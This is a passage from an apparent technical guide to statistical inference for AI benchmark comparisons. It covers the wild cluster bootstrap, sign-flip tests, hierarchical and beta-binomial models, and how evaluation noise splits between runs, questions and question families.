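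The sign-flip test assumes only symmetry. Under that assumption, the probability that five clusters all give results in the same direction is 1 in 16, so the test's p-value cannot be lower than that. The t distribution can give a p-value of 0.001 with five clusters, but only by assuming a shape for the tails that five observations cannot confirm.

### What changes when the null is not imposed

Some analysts skip step 2 and use the residuals from the ordinary regression. The artificial data then have a true difference equal to the observed one, so the analyst measures each artificial estimate from that value instead of from zero. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022) recommends the restricted version, which imposes the null, because it is generally more accurate than this unrestricted version when there are few clusters.

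In the example, subtracting the observed difference of 0.25 from each question changes the family totals, in thirds, to 1.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5, −2.5 and 1.5. These are smaller overall than the original totals because the observed average lies in the middle of the data. If the null were true, the original totals would be the chance errors, and the unrestricted version would replace them with deviations that are too small on average.

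As a result, flipping the signs of the unrestricted totals never produces a difference of more than 0.194, so a test based on raw differences would give the observed 0.25 a p-value of zero. Using the t-statistic corrects much of this problem, because the standard errors computed from the sign-flipped data shrink too. The observed t-statistic is 2.42, and two of the 64 patterns exceed it, both with a value of 3.5. The unrestricted p-value is therefore 0.031, compared with 0.125 when the analyst imposes the null.

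The unrestricted version is still useful as a check. Roodman and colleagues note that restricted p-values are often modestly larger than unrestricted ones, and that a wide gap suggests the test may be unreliable. The gap in the example is a warning that, with only six families and tied totals, the details of the method affect the result.

The artificial differences also spread more widely when the null is imposed. Without imposing the null, their standard deviation is 0.094, exactly the clustered standard error without its small-sample correction. Imposing it raises the figure to 0.139, because the restricted version treats A's lead as part of the noise. Neither figure is meant as an error bar. The method was designed to produce p-values and confidence intervals without relying on the normal curve, and turning its spread into a standard error would bring that reliance back.

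### Other weights

Rademacher weights are plus or minus one with equal probability. Any random weight with mean 0 and variance 1 preserves the average and variance of the residuals, but the choice of weight affects the shape of their distribution. Skewness is preserved if the weight's third moment (the average of its cube) is 1, and the tails are preserved if its fourth moment is 1.

| Weights | Possible values | Third moment | Fourth moment | Samples with six clusters |
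|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rademacher | −1, +1 | 0 | 1 | 64 |
| Mammen | −0.618, +1.618 | 1 | 2 | 64 |
| Webb | ±0.707, ±1, ±1.225 | 0 | 1.17 | 46,656 |

Mammen's weights take the negative value with probability 0.724, which gives them an average of zero. They preserve skewness, which may suit lopsided data, but their fourth moment of 2 exaggerates extreme values. No distribution of weights preserves all of the first four moments. Roodman and colleagues report that Rademacher weights usually do better in simulations, although they make the artificial errors symmetric even when the real ones are not.

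Webb's weights take six equally likely values to increase the number of possible samples. With five clusters, there are 7,776 samples instead of the 32 possible with Rademacher weights. In six of the 7,776, every cluster gets the same weight, so the t-statistic equals the observed one apart from its sign. The p-value therefore cannot fall below 6/7,776, or about 0.0008. Roodman and colleagues prefer Webb's weights to Rademacher weights when there are fewer than about 10 or 12 clusters.

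But finer p-values don't add evidence. Webb's weights don't all square to 1, so the bootstrap no longer corresponds to the sign-flip test and loses that test's exact guarantee. Canay and colleagues' results for few clusters also require Rademacher weights and an imposed null. If an evaluator with five families gets a p-value of 0.02 from Webb's weights, trusting it means relying on simulations that found the method accurate in similar settings, whereas a sign-flip p-value of 0.0625 is valid under symmetry alone.

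### Confidence intervals

The analyst gets a 95% confidence interval by inverting the test, which means testing many possible values of the true difference δ and keeping those with p-values above 0.05. To test a value δ₀, the analyst subtracts it from every paired difference, recomputes the family totals and then flips their signs.

With six families of equal size, the test rejects δ₀ only if all six family averages lie on the same side of it, because the p-value falls to 2/64 only in that case. The 95% interval therefore runs from the lowest family average to the highest, which in the example is −0.167 to 0.500. If each family average is distributed symmetrically about the true difference, this interval covers the true difference at least 96.9% of the time. With five families, the test cannot reject any value, so the interval includes every possible difference, from −1 to 1.

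| Method, with families as clusters | p-value for no difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Clustered standard error, normal curve | 0.015 | 0.048 to 0.452 |
| Clustered standard error, t distribution | 0.060 | −0.015 to 0.515 |
| Wild cluster bootstrap, null not imposed | 0.031 | 0.009 to 0.491 |
| Wild cluster bootstrap, null imposed | 0.125 | −0.167 to 0.500 |

All four rows use the same six family totals. Only the restricted bootstrap gives an interval that is not centred on the observed difference of 0.25. This interval extends further below 0.25 than above it because the lowest family average is further from 0.25 than the highest.

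The interval also requires a stronger symmetry assumption than the test of no difference. When two models are equally good, swapping their labels justifies flipping signs around zero. This argument doesn't work for a difference of 0.3, so the analyst has to assume that the family averages scatter symmetrically around the true difference.

In larger problems, the restricted version requires a search over values of δ₀, because each value gives new residuals and so new artificial data. The unrestricted version is quicker because it uses the same set of artificial t-statistics for every value. MacKinnon still recommends intervals from the restricted version, which did better than several alternatives in simulations.

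### Compared with drawing clusters with replacement

The cluster bootstrap usually leaves some families out of an artificial benchmark and repeats others. With six families, only 1.5% of artificial benchmarks contain each family exactly once, and about a third are missing family 5, the only one that favours B. The wild cluster bootstrap keeps all six families in every artificial data set and changes only the signs of their residuals.

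This matters more when the families differ in size. Suppose one family has 100 questions and five have 10 each. A cluster bootstrap draw can contain from 60 to 600 questions, depending on how often it includes the large family, while a wild bootstrap data set always has 150. *Cluster-Robust Inference* suggests that keeping the real cluster sizes is part of why the wild bootstrap is more accurate. It also recommends reporting the number of clusters and their median and maximum sizes, since the method becomes less reliable as clusters become fewer and more unequal in size.

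The cluster bootstrap is better suited to statistics such as Cohen's kappa, which have no simple residual whose sign could be flipped to produce a new value. For models fitted by maximum likelihood, such as the S-shaped curves used for right-or-wrong outcomes, a related method called the score bootstrap applies random weights to each cluster's contribution to the fit. The wild cluster bootstrap is easier to justify for a difference in average scores with few families, because under symmetry its error rate doesn't depend on having many clusters.

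### Software

The main program is boottest, which Roodman and colleagues wrote for the statistics package Stata. By default it imposes the null and uses Rademacher weights, but it also offers Mammen's and Webb's weights. It finds confidence intervals by inverting the test. When the requested number of samples exceeds the number of possible sign patterns, it goes through all the patterns instead of drawing them at random.

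The program is fast because it does most of the calculation only once and then works with cluster totals instead of individual observations. On MacKinnon's data of more than a million observations, computing a p-value from 99,999 artificial samples took less than 30 seconds.

MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2023), in *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference*, list a Julia version of boottest, callable from R, Python or Stata, and the R package fwildclusterboot. They also propose new variants of the wild cluster bootstrap based on the jackknife, which recomputes the estimate with each cluster left out in turn. For an average over families of equal size, the jackknife standard error equals the clustered one with the G/(G − 1) correction, so replacing one with the other leaves the p-value unchanged. The variants are mainly useful when cluster sizes differ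 greatly.

Users with few clusters should check how their software counts ties. In 2018, boottest counted only artificial t-statistics strictly larger than the observed one, which would give a p-value of 0.031 instead of 0.125 in the twelve-question example. For a difference in average scores over equal families, a short script can avoid the problem by listing every sign pattern. With 16 families there are 65,536 patterns, few enough for a laptop. With many more families, the script can draw patterns at random and add the observed one. If 26 of 999 random patterns are at least as extreme as the observed one, the p-value is 27/1,000, or 0.027.

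## The case for a hierarchical model instead of resampling

With five families or fewer, the sign-flip test cannot find a significant difference between two AI models, because it assumes so little about the data. A hierarchical model requires more assumptions. The analyst describes how the marks arise and fits that description to them. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) sets out the simplest version, for a single AI model. Each question has its own probability of success, drawn from an unknown distribution of difficulties, and the results of the runs vary around that probability. Fuller versions add an effect for each question family and an ability for each AI model.

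### A logistic mixed model

These models usually work with log-odds. The odds of success are p/(1 − p), so a 75% chance has odds of 3, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Log-odds can take any value, so adding effects together never produces a probability above 100%. For AI model m attempting question i from family g,

log[ p/(1 − p) ] = θₘ − bᵢ − f_g + c_mi + h_mg.

Here θₘ is the AI model's ability, bᵢ is the question's difficulty and f_g is the difficulty shared by a whole family of questions. The interaction term c_mi is how much better the AI model does on this question than expected from its ability, and h_mg is the same interaction for the family. The analyst estimates each ability separately, as a fixed effect. The other terms are random effects, which the analyst assumes follow normal curves centred on zero, with widths estimated from the data. A statistical model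 with both fixed and random effects is called a mixed model.

An interval for the difference between A and B then takes three steps:

1. Draw a set of abilities and curve widths that fits the data. In a Bayesian analysis the draws come from the posterior distribution, which combines the data with a prior, a statement of which values were plausible beforehand.
2. Use these values to simulate many new families and questions, and average A's probability of success minus B's.
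3. Repeat thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the averages.

The second step is necessary because a lead in log-odds has no fixed size in percentage points. A lead of 1 raises a 50% chance to 73%, but a 95% chance to only 98%.

Some analysts leave out the interactions. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) compares language models on a literature-review task, with an effect for each language model, question and source paper. It finds no strong evidence that four of them differ from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Without interactions, the analysis assumes that A's lead over B in log-odds is the same on every question, so the choice of questions adds almost nothing to the width of the interval for that lead.

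The twelve-question example shows the danger of assuming that A's odds of success are the same multiple of B's on every question, even when each question has its own difficulty. Under that assumption, the Mantel–Haenszel formula, a standard way to estimate the multiple, gives 10, with a 95% interval of 3.2 to 32, which appears to show a clear lead for A. But on question 5a, A succeeded 6 times and B 9 times. If A's odds were 10 times B's, a split of their 15 successes that unfavourable to A would have a probability of about 1 in 1,400. The assumption therefore fails, and the analyst needs the interaction terms.

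### Where the extra precision comes from

Modelling how questions group into families does not by itself narrow the interval. In the example, fitting a mixed model with a family effect to the paired differences gives a standard error of 0.103 for A's lead, exactly what the clustered formula gives with its small-sample correction. The two match because the families are the same size and the model uses only the paired differences.

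Here the hierarchical model adds better estimates for single families through partial pooling. It pulls each family's estimate towards the overall average, and pulls harder when the family's own data are noisy. In family 5, where B led by 0.167, the estimate moves about a third of the way to the overall average, which is a lead of 0.25 for A. This shrinks B's lead to about 0.02, so the best guess is that A and B are about equally good on that repository.

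A logistic model fitted to many AI models at once can also estimate the overall score more precisely, because it uses all their answers to estimate how difficulty varies. NIST compared the methods on GPQA-Diamond, using a selection of its 22 language models. For generalized accuracy, the intervals were widest for simple averages, narrower for averages over repeated runs, and narrowest for mixed models. The scores were similar. Part of the narrowing comes from the repeated runs, which a question bootstrap can also use, and modelling accounts for the rest.

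Keller and colleagues also tested mixed models on simulated data, where the true accuracy is known, and found that the models could estimate it correctly with less uncertainty. According to NIST, this requires a well-specified model, meaning one whose assumptions suit the data.

The fitted effects are themselves informative. On GPQA-Diamond, chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. An unexpectedly hard question may have a faulty answer key. NIST also used mixed models to split the variance for the two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, and it made the same kind of comparison between languages on Global-MMLU Lite, a multilingual test.

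### HiBayES and comparisons with little data

Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute have built a Bayesian hierarchical model for evaluations. In *HiBayES* (2025), they recommend it especially when an evaluation has fewer than 20 data points, as can happen when one agent task costs hundreds of dollars to run.

In their first example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. Pooling all the answers gives 78% because there are more reasoning questions, while the hierarchical model puts overall performance about midway between the two domains. The two methods estimate different quantities, and an analyst who wants the domains to count equally can average 47% and 84%. For these two domains alone, the standard error of that average is about 0.7 points. The hierarchical model is needed only if coding and reasoning stand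 for a wider population of domains, and two domains provide very little information about such a population.

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, compares naive confidence intervals, a bootstrap over questions, a cluster bootstrap and hierarchical Bayesian models. On question-answering benchmarks, the methods that ignored the hierarchy gave biased estimates that could make models appear to differ when they don't. On an agentic benchmark, the cluster bootstrap's estimates shifted substantially with the amount of data. The hierarchical model's estimates of how much reasoning helps were four times less sensitive to the amount of data.

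That stability is limited evidence for the hierarchical model. A bootstrap normally measures an estimate's spread without changing the estimate, so the comparison is largely between raw and partially pooled estimates. An estimate that gives the raw average a weight of one quarter and a fixed value the rest moves only a quarter as much as the raw average, even if the fixed value is wrong. Accuracy is a better test, and Llewellyn and Gray, in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, report 4 to 73% improvements in mean absolute error on tests of resistance to adversarial prompts. Their hierarchical model also infers groups of related prompts from numerical representations of the text, which helps when a benchmark has no family labels.

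Luettgau and colleagues also propose treating two AI models as equivalent in performance if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. This rule is unsafe with little data. If two models each solve 5 of 10 questions, their intervals coincide, but the true difference could be more than 30 percentage points. Using an interval for the difference itself avoids this mistake.

### More variation than coin flips

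If a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly and its runs are independent, it will usually succeed on three to six of nine runs. But agents often succeed on every run of a question or fail on every run. Luettgau and colleagues found this pattern on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 assistant tasks that they ran about ten times per setting. Statisticians call data overdispersed when the number of successes varies more than it would if each run were an independent coin flip with the predicted probability.

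The beta-binomial model allows for this. Instead of using the predicted probability μ directly, it draws a separate probability for each pairing of an AI model with a question, from a beta distribution (a flexible curve between 0 and 1) with mean μ. A concentration parameter κ controls how close the draws stay to μ. The number of successes in K runs then has the variance

K μ(1 − μ) × [ 1 + (K − 1)/(κ + 1) ].

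The part outside the square brackets is the variance for independent coin flips. With κ = 3 and nine runs, the bracket equals 3, so the nine runs give as much information about μ as three independent runs would. No number of runs can give more information than κ + 1 independent runs, which is four here.

Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, added κ to a Rasch model, in which success depends only on ability minus difficulty. This markedly improved the fit on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents that use software tools. The ranking of agents hardly changed (correlation at least 0.995), but standard approaches substantially underestimated the uncertainty. Overdispersion therefore matters more for deciding whether two neighbours on a leaderboard really differ than for ranking the agents.

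*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) fitted the same kind of model to scanners that searched for 95 known security flaws, with four passes each. The beta-binomial beat the coin-flip version by 155 units of expected log predictive density, which measures how well a model predicts data left out of the fit. The gap had a standard error of 21.

Runs can be overdispersed even if none affects another. If question 5a suits model B better than model A, A's runs can be fully independent and still succeed less often than ability and difficulty predict. The beta-binomial gives the same probabilities in this case as when a server fault spoils several runs of one question together. In the first case, it accounts for variation that the interaction c_mi would otherwise capture. The distinction matters for benchmark accuracy because a lasting weakness on 5a is part of the score on those fixed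 questions, whereas a server fault is noise.

The beta-binomial extension can greatly improve coverage. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) tested it on language models that judged the same answers repeatedly. The coin-flip model's intervals missed the judges' false acceptance rate, computed from human labels, in all 42 settings. The beta-binomial intervals contained it in 19 of 21 settings on one data set, but in only 12 of 21 on a harder one.

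A single beta distribution may also have the wrong shape, so *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) uses mixtures of several. The shape is especially important for measures such as pass^k, the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed. Two models can have the same average accuracy of 50%, but one with a 50% chance on every task has a pass^5 of about 3%, while one that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest has a pass^5 of 50%. An evaluator with only three runs per task has to infer pass^5 from the fitted distribution.

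### When the data cannot check the assumptions

With hundreds of questions, an analyst can plot the estimated difficulties and see whether they resemble a normal curve, but six families are too few for such a check. In the twelve-question example, even the amount of variation between families is unclear. The best estimate of the family variance is 0.9 times the variance between questions within a family, but the 95% interval runs from 0 to about 9 times, and that interval assumes normal curves.

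When the data contain so little information, the estimate depends heavily on the prior. Luettgau and colleagues compare two AI models using a prior under which the standard deviation between models' abilities is probably below 0.2 log-odds. Their benchmarks have 257 to 3,498 questions each, so the data can outweigh this prior, but the twelve questions in the example are too few to do so. In the constant-odds version of the example, this prior would cut the estimate of A's odds from about 10 times B's to between 2 and 3 times. An evaluator who expected the two models to be similar might defend that estimate, but it would come largely from that expectation.

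Very wide priors are not neutral either. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) uses a normal prior with a standard deviation of 10 for every effect and every spread. If question difficulties had a spread of 10 log-odds around an even chance, about 77% of questions would have success rates below 5% or above 95%. That would be odd for many school tests but reasonable for some agent benchmarks. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), about 68% of test configurations had a success rate of 0% and about 32% had 100%.

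Priors can affect comparisons between statistical models as well. On GAIA, Luettgau and colleagues found that the beta-binomial fitted better than the coin-flip model. But their prior makes a spread of task effects above 1 unlikely. With a spread of 1 around a 50% chance of success, 95% of tasks would have success rates between 12% and 88%, so the coin-flip model could not easily represent tasks that always succeed or always fail. Some of the beta-binomial's advantage may come from this restriction.

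Luettgau and colleagues reply that readers can criticize a prior when it is stated, and they recommend simulating data from the prior before the analysis to see whether the results look plausible. Analysts can also refit the model with several reasonable priors. If A's lead is clear under one prior and doubtful under another, the data alone are not enough to establish it. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, notes that mixed models are hard to fit to small samples, but also warns against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items.

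### The assumptions behind resampling

Modellers can also answer that resampling makes assumptions too, which analysts rarely state. Drawing questions with replacement treats them as independent draws from one population, but benchmark makers seldom choose questions that way. Siska, Marazopoulou and colleagues, in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, add that the relevant population depends on the model's intended use. *Position* (2025) argues that evaluations need an explicit theory of capability. It presents the cluster bootstrap as inference under one such theory, classical test theory, in which an observed score is a true score plus error.

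The reply shows that resampling requires assumptions, but a hierarchical model requires more. It also treats the questions as draws from a population, since its results extend to new questions only if their difficulties follow the distribution fitted to the old ones. In addition, it makes assumptions about normal curves, log-odds and priors. An evaluator can see how much these contribute by computing the clustered interval from the same marks. If the hierarchical model's interval is much narrower, the evaluator should be able to say whether the extra precision comes from other AI models' answers, the assumed curves or the prior.

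## How much noise comes from runs, questions and question families

The methods differ mainly in which sources of noise they count. When one source is much larger than the rest, the choice of method matters little as long as they count that source, because standard errors combine through their squares. If the choice of questions contributes 3 points and run noise contributes 1 point, the total is √(9 + 1), or 3.16 points. Leaving out run noise makes the error bar only 5% too narrow, while leaving out the choice of questions makes it 68% too narrow.

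### Wang's comparison of all pairs of models

Wang made the largest set of measurements, computing the variance of the paired difference for every pair of models with question-level results on a benchmark. Where the data had several answers per question, Wang split this variance into question noise and run noise. The study covers more than 100,000 pairs, but many share a model, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent pairs would. The plots include only pairs whose scores lie within five standard errors of each other, since larger differences are not in doubt.

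In these comparisons, run noise typically exceeds question noise. Wang had about 1,000 answers per question from each model on MATH500, where the standard error from questions is usually less than half the standard error from single runs. The question variance Q is then less than a quarter of the run variance R, so the intraclass correlation r = Q/(Q + R) is below 0.2.

The gap was wider in a training experiment on SWE-bench Verified. Wang compared two models trained separately from the same checkpoint (a saved copy of a partly trained model). The question standard error was about a sixth of the run standard error, which gives an r of about 0.03. With one answer per task, the difference between the models was 1.7 standard errors from zero. Averaging each model's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised this to 3.5. This is almost exactly the improvement expected with an r of 0.03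 if successive checkpoints behave like repeated runs of one model.

Temperature can change whether runs or questions contribute more noise. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about short programs, most of the noise came from runs at temperature 0.8 and from questions at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. Miller warned about this shift from run noise to question noise at lower temperatures.

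The total noise is easier to predict than how it splits among its sources. On most benchmarks, the paired variance with one run per model is close to p(1 − p), where p is the models' accuracy. The standard error of the difference between two models is therefore about the same as the standard error of one model's score. With 50% accuracy on 500 tasks, that is 2.2 percentage points.

Wang's findings come only from benchmarks that mark answers as correct or incorrect, and they don't account for question families. On multiple-choice tests, the total noise differs from the prediction when models are close to guessing. Some Llama results also had unusually high question noise, probably because of faulty settings. The public SWE-bench leaderboard has only one answer per task, so it gives the total noise for agents but not the split between questions and runs.

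### Why pairing removes question noise but not run noise

Subtracting scores question by question removes the difficulty that two models share, but their run noise is independent and doesn't cancel. If each model has question variance Q and run variance R, and their true question means have a correlation of c, the paired difference has

question variance 2Q(1 − c) and run variance 2R.

With c = 0.8, pairing removes 80% of the question variance and none of the run variance.

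The twelve-question example shows the same effect. After we subtract the run noise left in the nine-run averages, the question variance is 0.115 for A and 0.160 for B. Pairing lowers the question variance of the difference from their sum, 0.275, to 0.0625, but leaves its run variance at 0.1875. So r falls from about 0.6 for each model's own score to 0.25 for the difference.

This also explains why the total is so predictable. Suppose two models have the same chance u of answering any given question, and u follows a beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p, which puts most questions near 0 or 1. Each model's own variance then splits evenly between questions and runs, so r = 0.5. The question variance of the paired difference is zero, and its run variance is the average of 2u(1 − u), which equals p(1 − p). However, the theory does not explain Wang's finding that the total stays close to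 this value even at low temperature, where question noise is far from zero.

### Intraclass correlations on MMLU-Pro

Similar average scores don't guarantee a small r. In its comparison of step-by-step and direct prompting, Indeed also estimated r for the paired differences:

| Model | Maths: gain from reasoning (points) | Maths: r | Biology: gain from reasoning (points) | Biology: r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
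| Gemma 3 12B | 42.3 | 0.89 | 4.7 | 0.87 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.7 | 0.80 | −0.6 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.6 | 0.29 | −17.4 | 0.35 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | −0.2 | 0.07 | 0.4 | 0.17 |
| Qwen 3 8B | −1.0 | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.00 |

For the two newest Qwen models, the two prompts gave nearly the same results on most questions, and most of the remaining difference was run noise. Gemma's gain in maths was large and concentrated on particular questions, so r was high. For Qwen 2.5 in biology, each prompt did better on different questions, so r was 0.58 even though the gains and losses nearly cancelled and the two scores differed by only 0.6 points.

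These values don't contradict Wang's, because Indeed worked at temperature zero, where run noise is usually lower, and changing the prompt can alter a model's behaviour more than switching to a similarly trained model. Indeed's run noise also includes any differences between providers, since its service could route requests to different ones.

### Agent benchmarks

Most measurements on agents are of single scores, before pairing. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* gives intraclass correlations from 64 attempts per question on GAIA and on FRAMES, a test of finding and combining facts from several documents. For other benchmarks, the published results are enough to calculate r.

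Bjarnason and colleagues report the standard deviation of whole-benchmark scores on SWE-bench Verified. Squaring it and multiplying by 500, the number of tasks, gives R, and the pass rate gives the total variance. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent attempted 128 tasks eight times each. It failed every attempt on 83 tasks, solved ten every time and had mixed results on 35. *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra five times on 50 tasks from OSWorld, which tests computer use. The agent got full credit every time on 42 tasks, four times out of five on two, and never on six.

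| Benchmark | Agent | r for a single score |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA, level 1 (easiest) | GPT-4o; GPT-5 | 0.56; 0.77 |
| GAIA, level 2 | GPT-4o; GPT-5 | 0.66; 0.75 |
| GAIA, level 3 (hardest) | GPT-4o; GPT-5 | 0.30; 0.63 |
| FRAMES, 50 questions | Eight systems | 0.50–0.74 |
| SWE-bench Verified | DeepSWE on R2E-Gym | about 0.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Devstral-2 on nano-agent | about 0.74 |
| 128 coding tasks | Small coding agent | 0.66 |
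| OSWorld, 50 tasks | GPT-6 Astra | 0.93 |

For a single agent's score, question noise is usually at least as large as the noise from one run. With four runs per task on the 128 coding tasks, the standard error from runs was 1.0 point, while the choice of tasks contributed about 2.8 points.

The two SWE-bench values are rough because each comes from only ten overall scores. As a check, DeepSWE solved 15.5% of tasks in five out of five attempts and Devstral-2 solved 49.1%, which implies values of about 0.6 and 0.7 if the success probabilities follow a beta distribution.

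Pairing lowers r more when the same tasks are hard for both agents. With Devstral-2's r of 0.74, run noise dominates the paired difference only if the two agents' true success rates correlate above 0.65 across tasks. With Astra's r of 0.93, the correlation must exceed 0.92. Wang's finding may therefore not hold for very consistent agents, even though run noise dominated in the SWE-bench training experiment.

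Newer agents are not always more consistent. GPT-5 had a higher r than GPT-4o at every level of GAIA, but on FRAMES its r was 0.50, compared with 0.74 for GPT-4o with search. Consistency also depends on how well an agent's ability matches the difficulty of the tasks. *AgentLens* (2026) used a mid-range model, GLM-5.1, to expose run noise, and the model passed 16 of the 32 test scenarios in some of the five runs and failed them in others.

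Uncorrected estimates of r from a few runs are too high. For GPT-5 on level 1 of GAIA, *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* gives 0.797 with two runs per question and 0.774 with 64. It attributes such declines to regression to the mean and recommends 8 to 32 or more runs. But its formula uses the plain variance of the question averages, which is Q + R/K rather than Q. If the true r is 0.774, that formula gives the published 0.797 with two runs. Subtracting R/K, as Wang does, removes this bias even with two runs, so an evaluator with many questions doesn't need dozens of runs per question.

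### Families and the design effect

Suppose that a benchmark has n questions in families of m questions each. Every question score, or paired difference, has variance V, and any two from the same family have correlation ρ. A family's total has m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, so its variance is

mV + m(m − 1)ρV = mV[1 + (m − 1)ρ].

Adding up the n/m independent families and dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

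(V/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The factor in square brackets is the design effect, the amount by which families multiply the variance. The standard error is multiplied by the square root of the design effect, and n questions carry as much information as n/(design effect) independent questions. In the twelve-question example, ρ is about 0.47 for the paired differences and m is 2, so the design effect is about 1.5.

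Because ρ is multiplied by m − 1, a tiny correlation matters in a large family. The design effect reaches 2 when ρ = 1/(m − 1), which is 1 in families of two and about 0.001 in families of 1,000. A topic that slightly favours one model adds a small error of the same sign to each question, so adding questions on the topic doesn't average it out.

Miller measured the effect of question families on single scores of Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each text, and MGSM has each maths problem in ten languages. Kotawala's *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) measured the effect on paired differences between neighbouring models in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, with the 14 subjects as families. The correlations for Miller's benchmarks are calculated from the published standard errors, assuming families of equal size.

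| Benchmark | Questions per family | ρ | Design effect | Standard error multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE-H | 3.3 | 0.09 | 1.2 | 1.10 |
| MGSM | 10 | 0.28 | 3.5 | 1.88 |
| DROP | 16 | 0.54 | 9.3 | 3.05 |
| MMLU-Pro, median pair | 859 | 0.001 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| MMLU-Pro, 4th against 5th | 859 | 0.036 | 31.5 | 5.6 |

Miller's figures probably overstate how much noise question families add to comparisons between models. If a passage is hard for both models, its difficulty raises ρ for each score but cancels in the difference. Only the variation in one model's advantage from family to family remains. On MMLU-Pro, this variation was close to zero for some pairs of models (two estimates were slightly negative) but large for others.

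The fourth- and fifth-placed models differ by 6.6 points. This gap is about 15 standard errors from zero if the questions are treated as independent, but only 2.6 if they are clustered by subject. With clustering, the 12,032 questions give about as much information about the gap as 382 independent questions would. Of the nine pairs of neighbouring models, four had too few questions for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of the observed size at the 5% level. Clustering by subject raised this to six.

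The result depends on how a family is defined. When Kotawala assigned questions to 14 groups at random, the correlation vanished and the count returned to four. Splitting each subject in half gave five. Grouping questions into four difficulty levels gave nine, but that grouping is hard to defend because the levels came from the same ten models' results, and a new benchmark would presumably also include easy and hard questions rather than a random draw of difficulty levels.

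By Abadie and colleagues' argument, an analyst should treat MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects as clusters only if the claim extends to subjects the benchmark leaves out. If the claim is about new questions in the same subjects, differences between subjects are not sampling noise, and a design effect of 31.5 would make the error bar far too wide. Clustering by passage is appropriate for DROP because any new version of the test would use new passages.

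Clustering has a relatively small effect in *What Proves You Wrong*, a benchmark of research ideas. Each group contains six comparisons among only four proposals, all based on the same papers. Resampling groups widens the error bars by 11 to 27%, which corresponds to design effects of 1.2 to 1.6.

### Dividing a budget between questions and runs

Runs of the same question are themselves a family of size K with correlation r. Writing V for Q + R, the variance of an average over n questions becomes

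(Q + R/K)/n = (V/n) × [1 + (K − 1)r]/K.

Compared with one run per question, K runs therefore multiply the width of the interval by

√{ [1 + (K − 1)r]/K }.

As K grows, this factor falls towards √r and never goes below it:

| Runs per question | r = 0.1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| Unlimited | 0.32 | 0.84 |

With r = 0.1, five runs nearly halve the interval. Extra runs narrow it only slightly when r = 0.7, and three runs are enough for most of that reduction. In all ten of Indeed's MMLU-Pro comparisons, the formula predicted the effect of five runs to within 0.06. When comparing models, r must be calculated from the paired differences, because the r of a single score would understate the benefit of extra runs.

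If a new question takes no more resources than another run, it is better to add questions. With a total of B = nK runs, the variance is (V/B) × [1 + (K − 1)r], which is smallest at K = 1. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* gives an example in which the question variance is five times the run variance. With 400 runs in total, 100 questions with four runs each give a standard error 68% lower than ten questions with 40 runs each.

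New questions usually cost more, because someone has to write and check them. Let a new question cost as much as w runs, where one run means an attempt by each model in the comparison. The total cost is then n(w + K), and the variance for a given budget is smallest when

K = √[ w(1 − r)/r ].

If a question costs as much as 20 runs, the best number of runs per question is about 13 for r = 0.1 and about 3 for r = 0.7. Indeed suggests a small pilot with three to five runs per question, which gives a first estimate of r.

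Families add another term. If the family effects have variance F and there are G families of equal size, the variance is

F/G + Q/n + R/(nK),

where Q is now the variance between questions within a family. More questions from the same families reduce only the last two terms. For a pair of models like the fourth and fifth on MMLU-Pro, neither more runs nor more questions in the same subjects would help much with a claim about new subjects.

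When a benchmark has no more questions to add, only more runs can reduce the noise. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement on SWE-bench Verified with 80% probability takes about 9 runs per agent, and a 1-point improvement about 36. These figures include only run noise, so they apply only to those 500 tasks. If the paired question variance were 0.05, the choice of tasks alone would contribute a standard error of 1 point. A true difference below 2.8 points on new tasks would then have less than an 80% chance of being detected, however many runs each agent had.

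A team that cares about a single task is at the other extreme. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimate that a reliable comparison of agents on their machine-learning task needs 39 to 113 runs per agent, given the differences they observed between agents.

### The data that would settle it for a given benchmark

The value of r for paired differences ranges from about 0 to 0.9, so an evaluator can't reuse a value from another benchmark, or from another pair of models on the same benchmark. Estimating r requires the score for every question, model and run, with at least two independent runs per question. Estimating family effects also requires a label for each question's source. Recording the time of each run would help reveal failures that affect many questions at once. Wang asks leaderboard maintainers to release question-level results, ideally with several answers per question.

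Few releases contain all of this. Bjarnason and colleagues published all their attempts on SWE-bench Verified, and the task names identify the repositories. Anyone could use these data to calculate paired question, run and repository variances, though only for three open-weight models.

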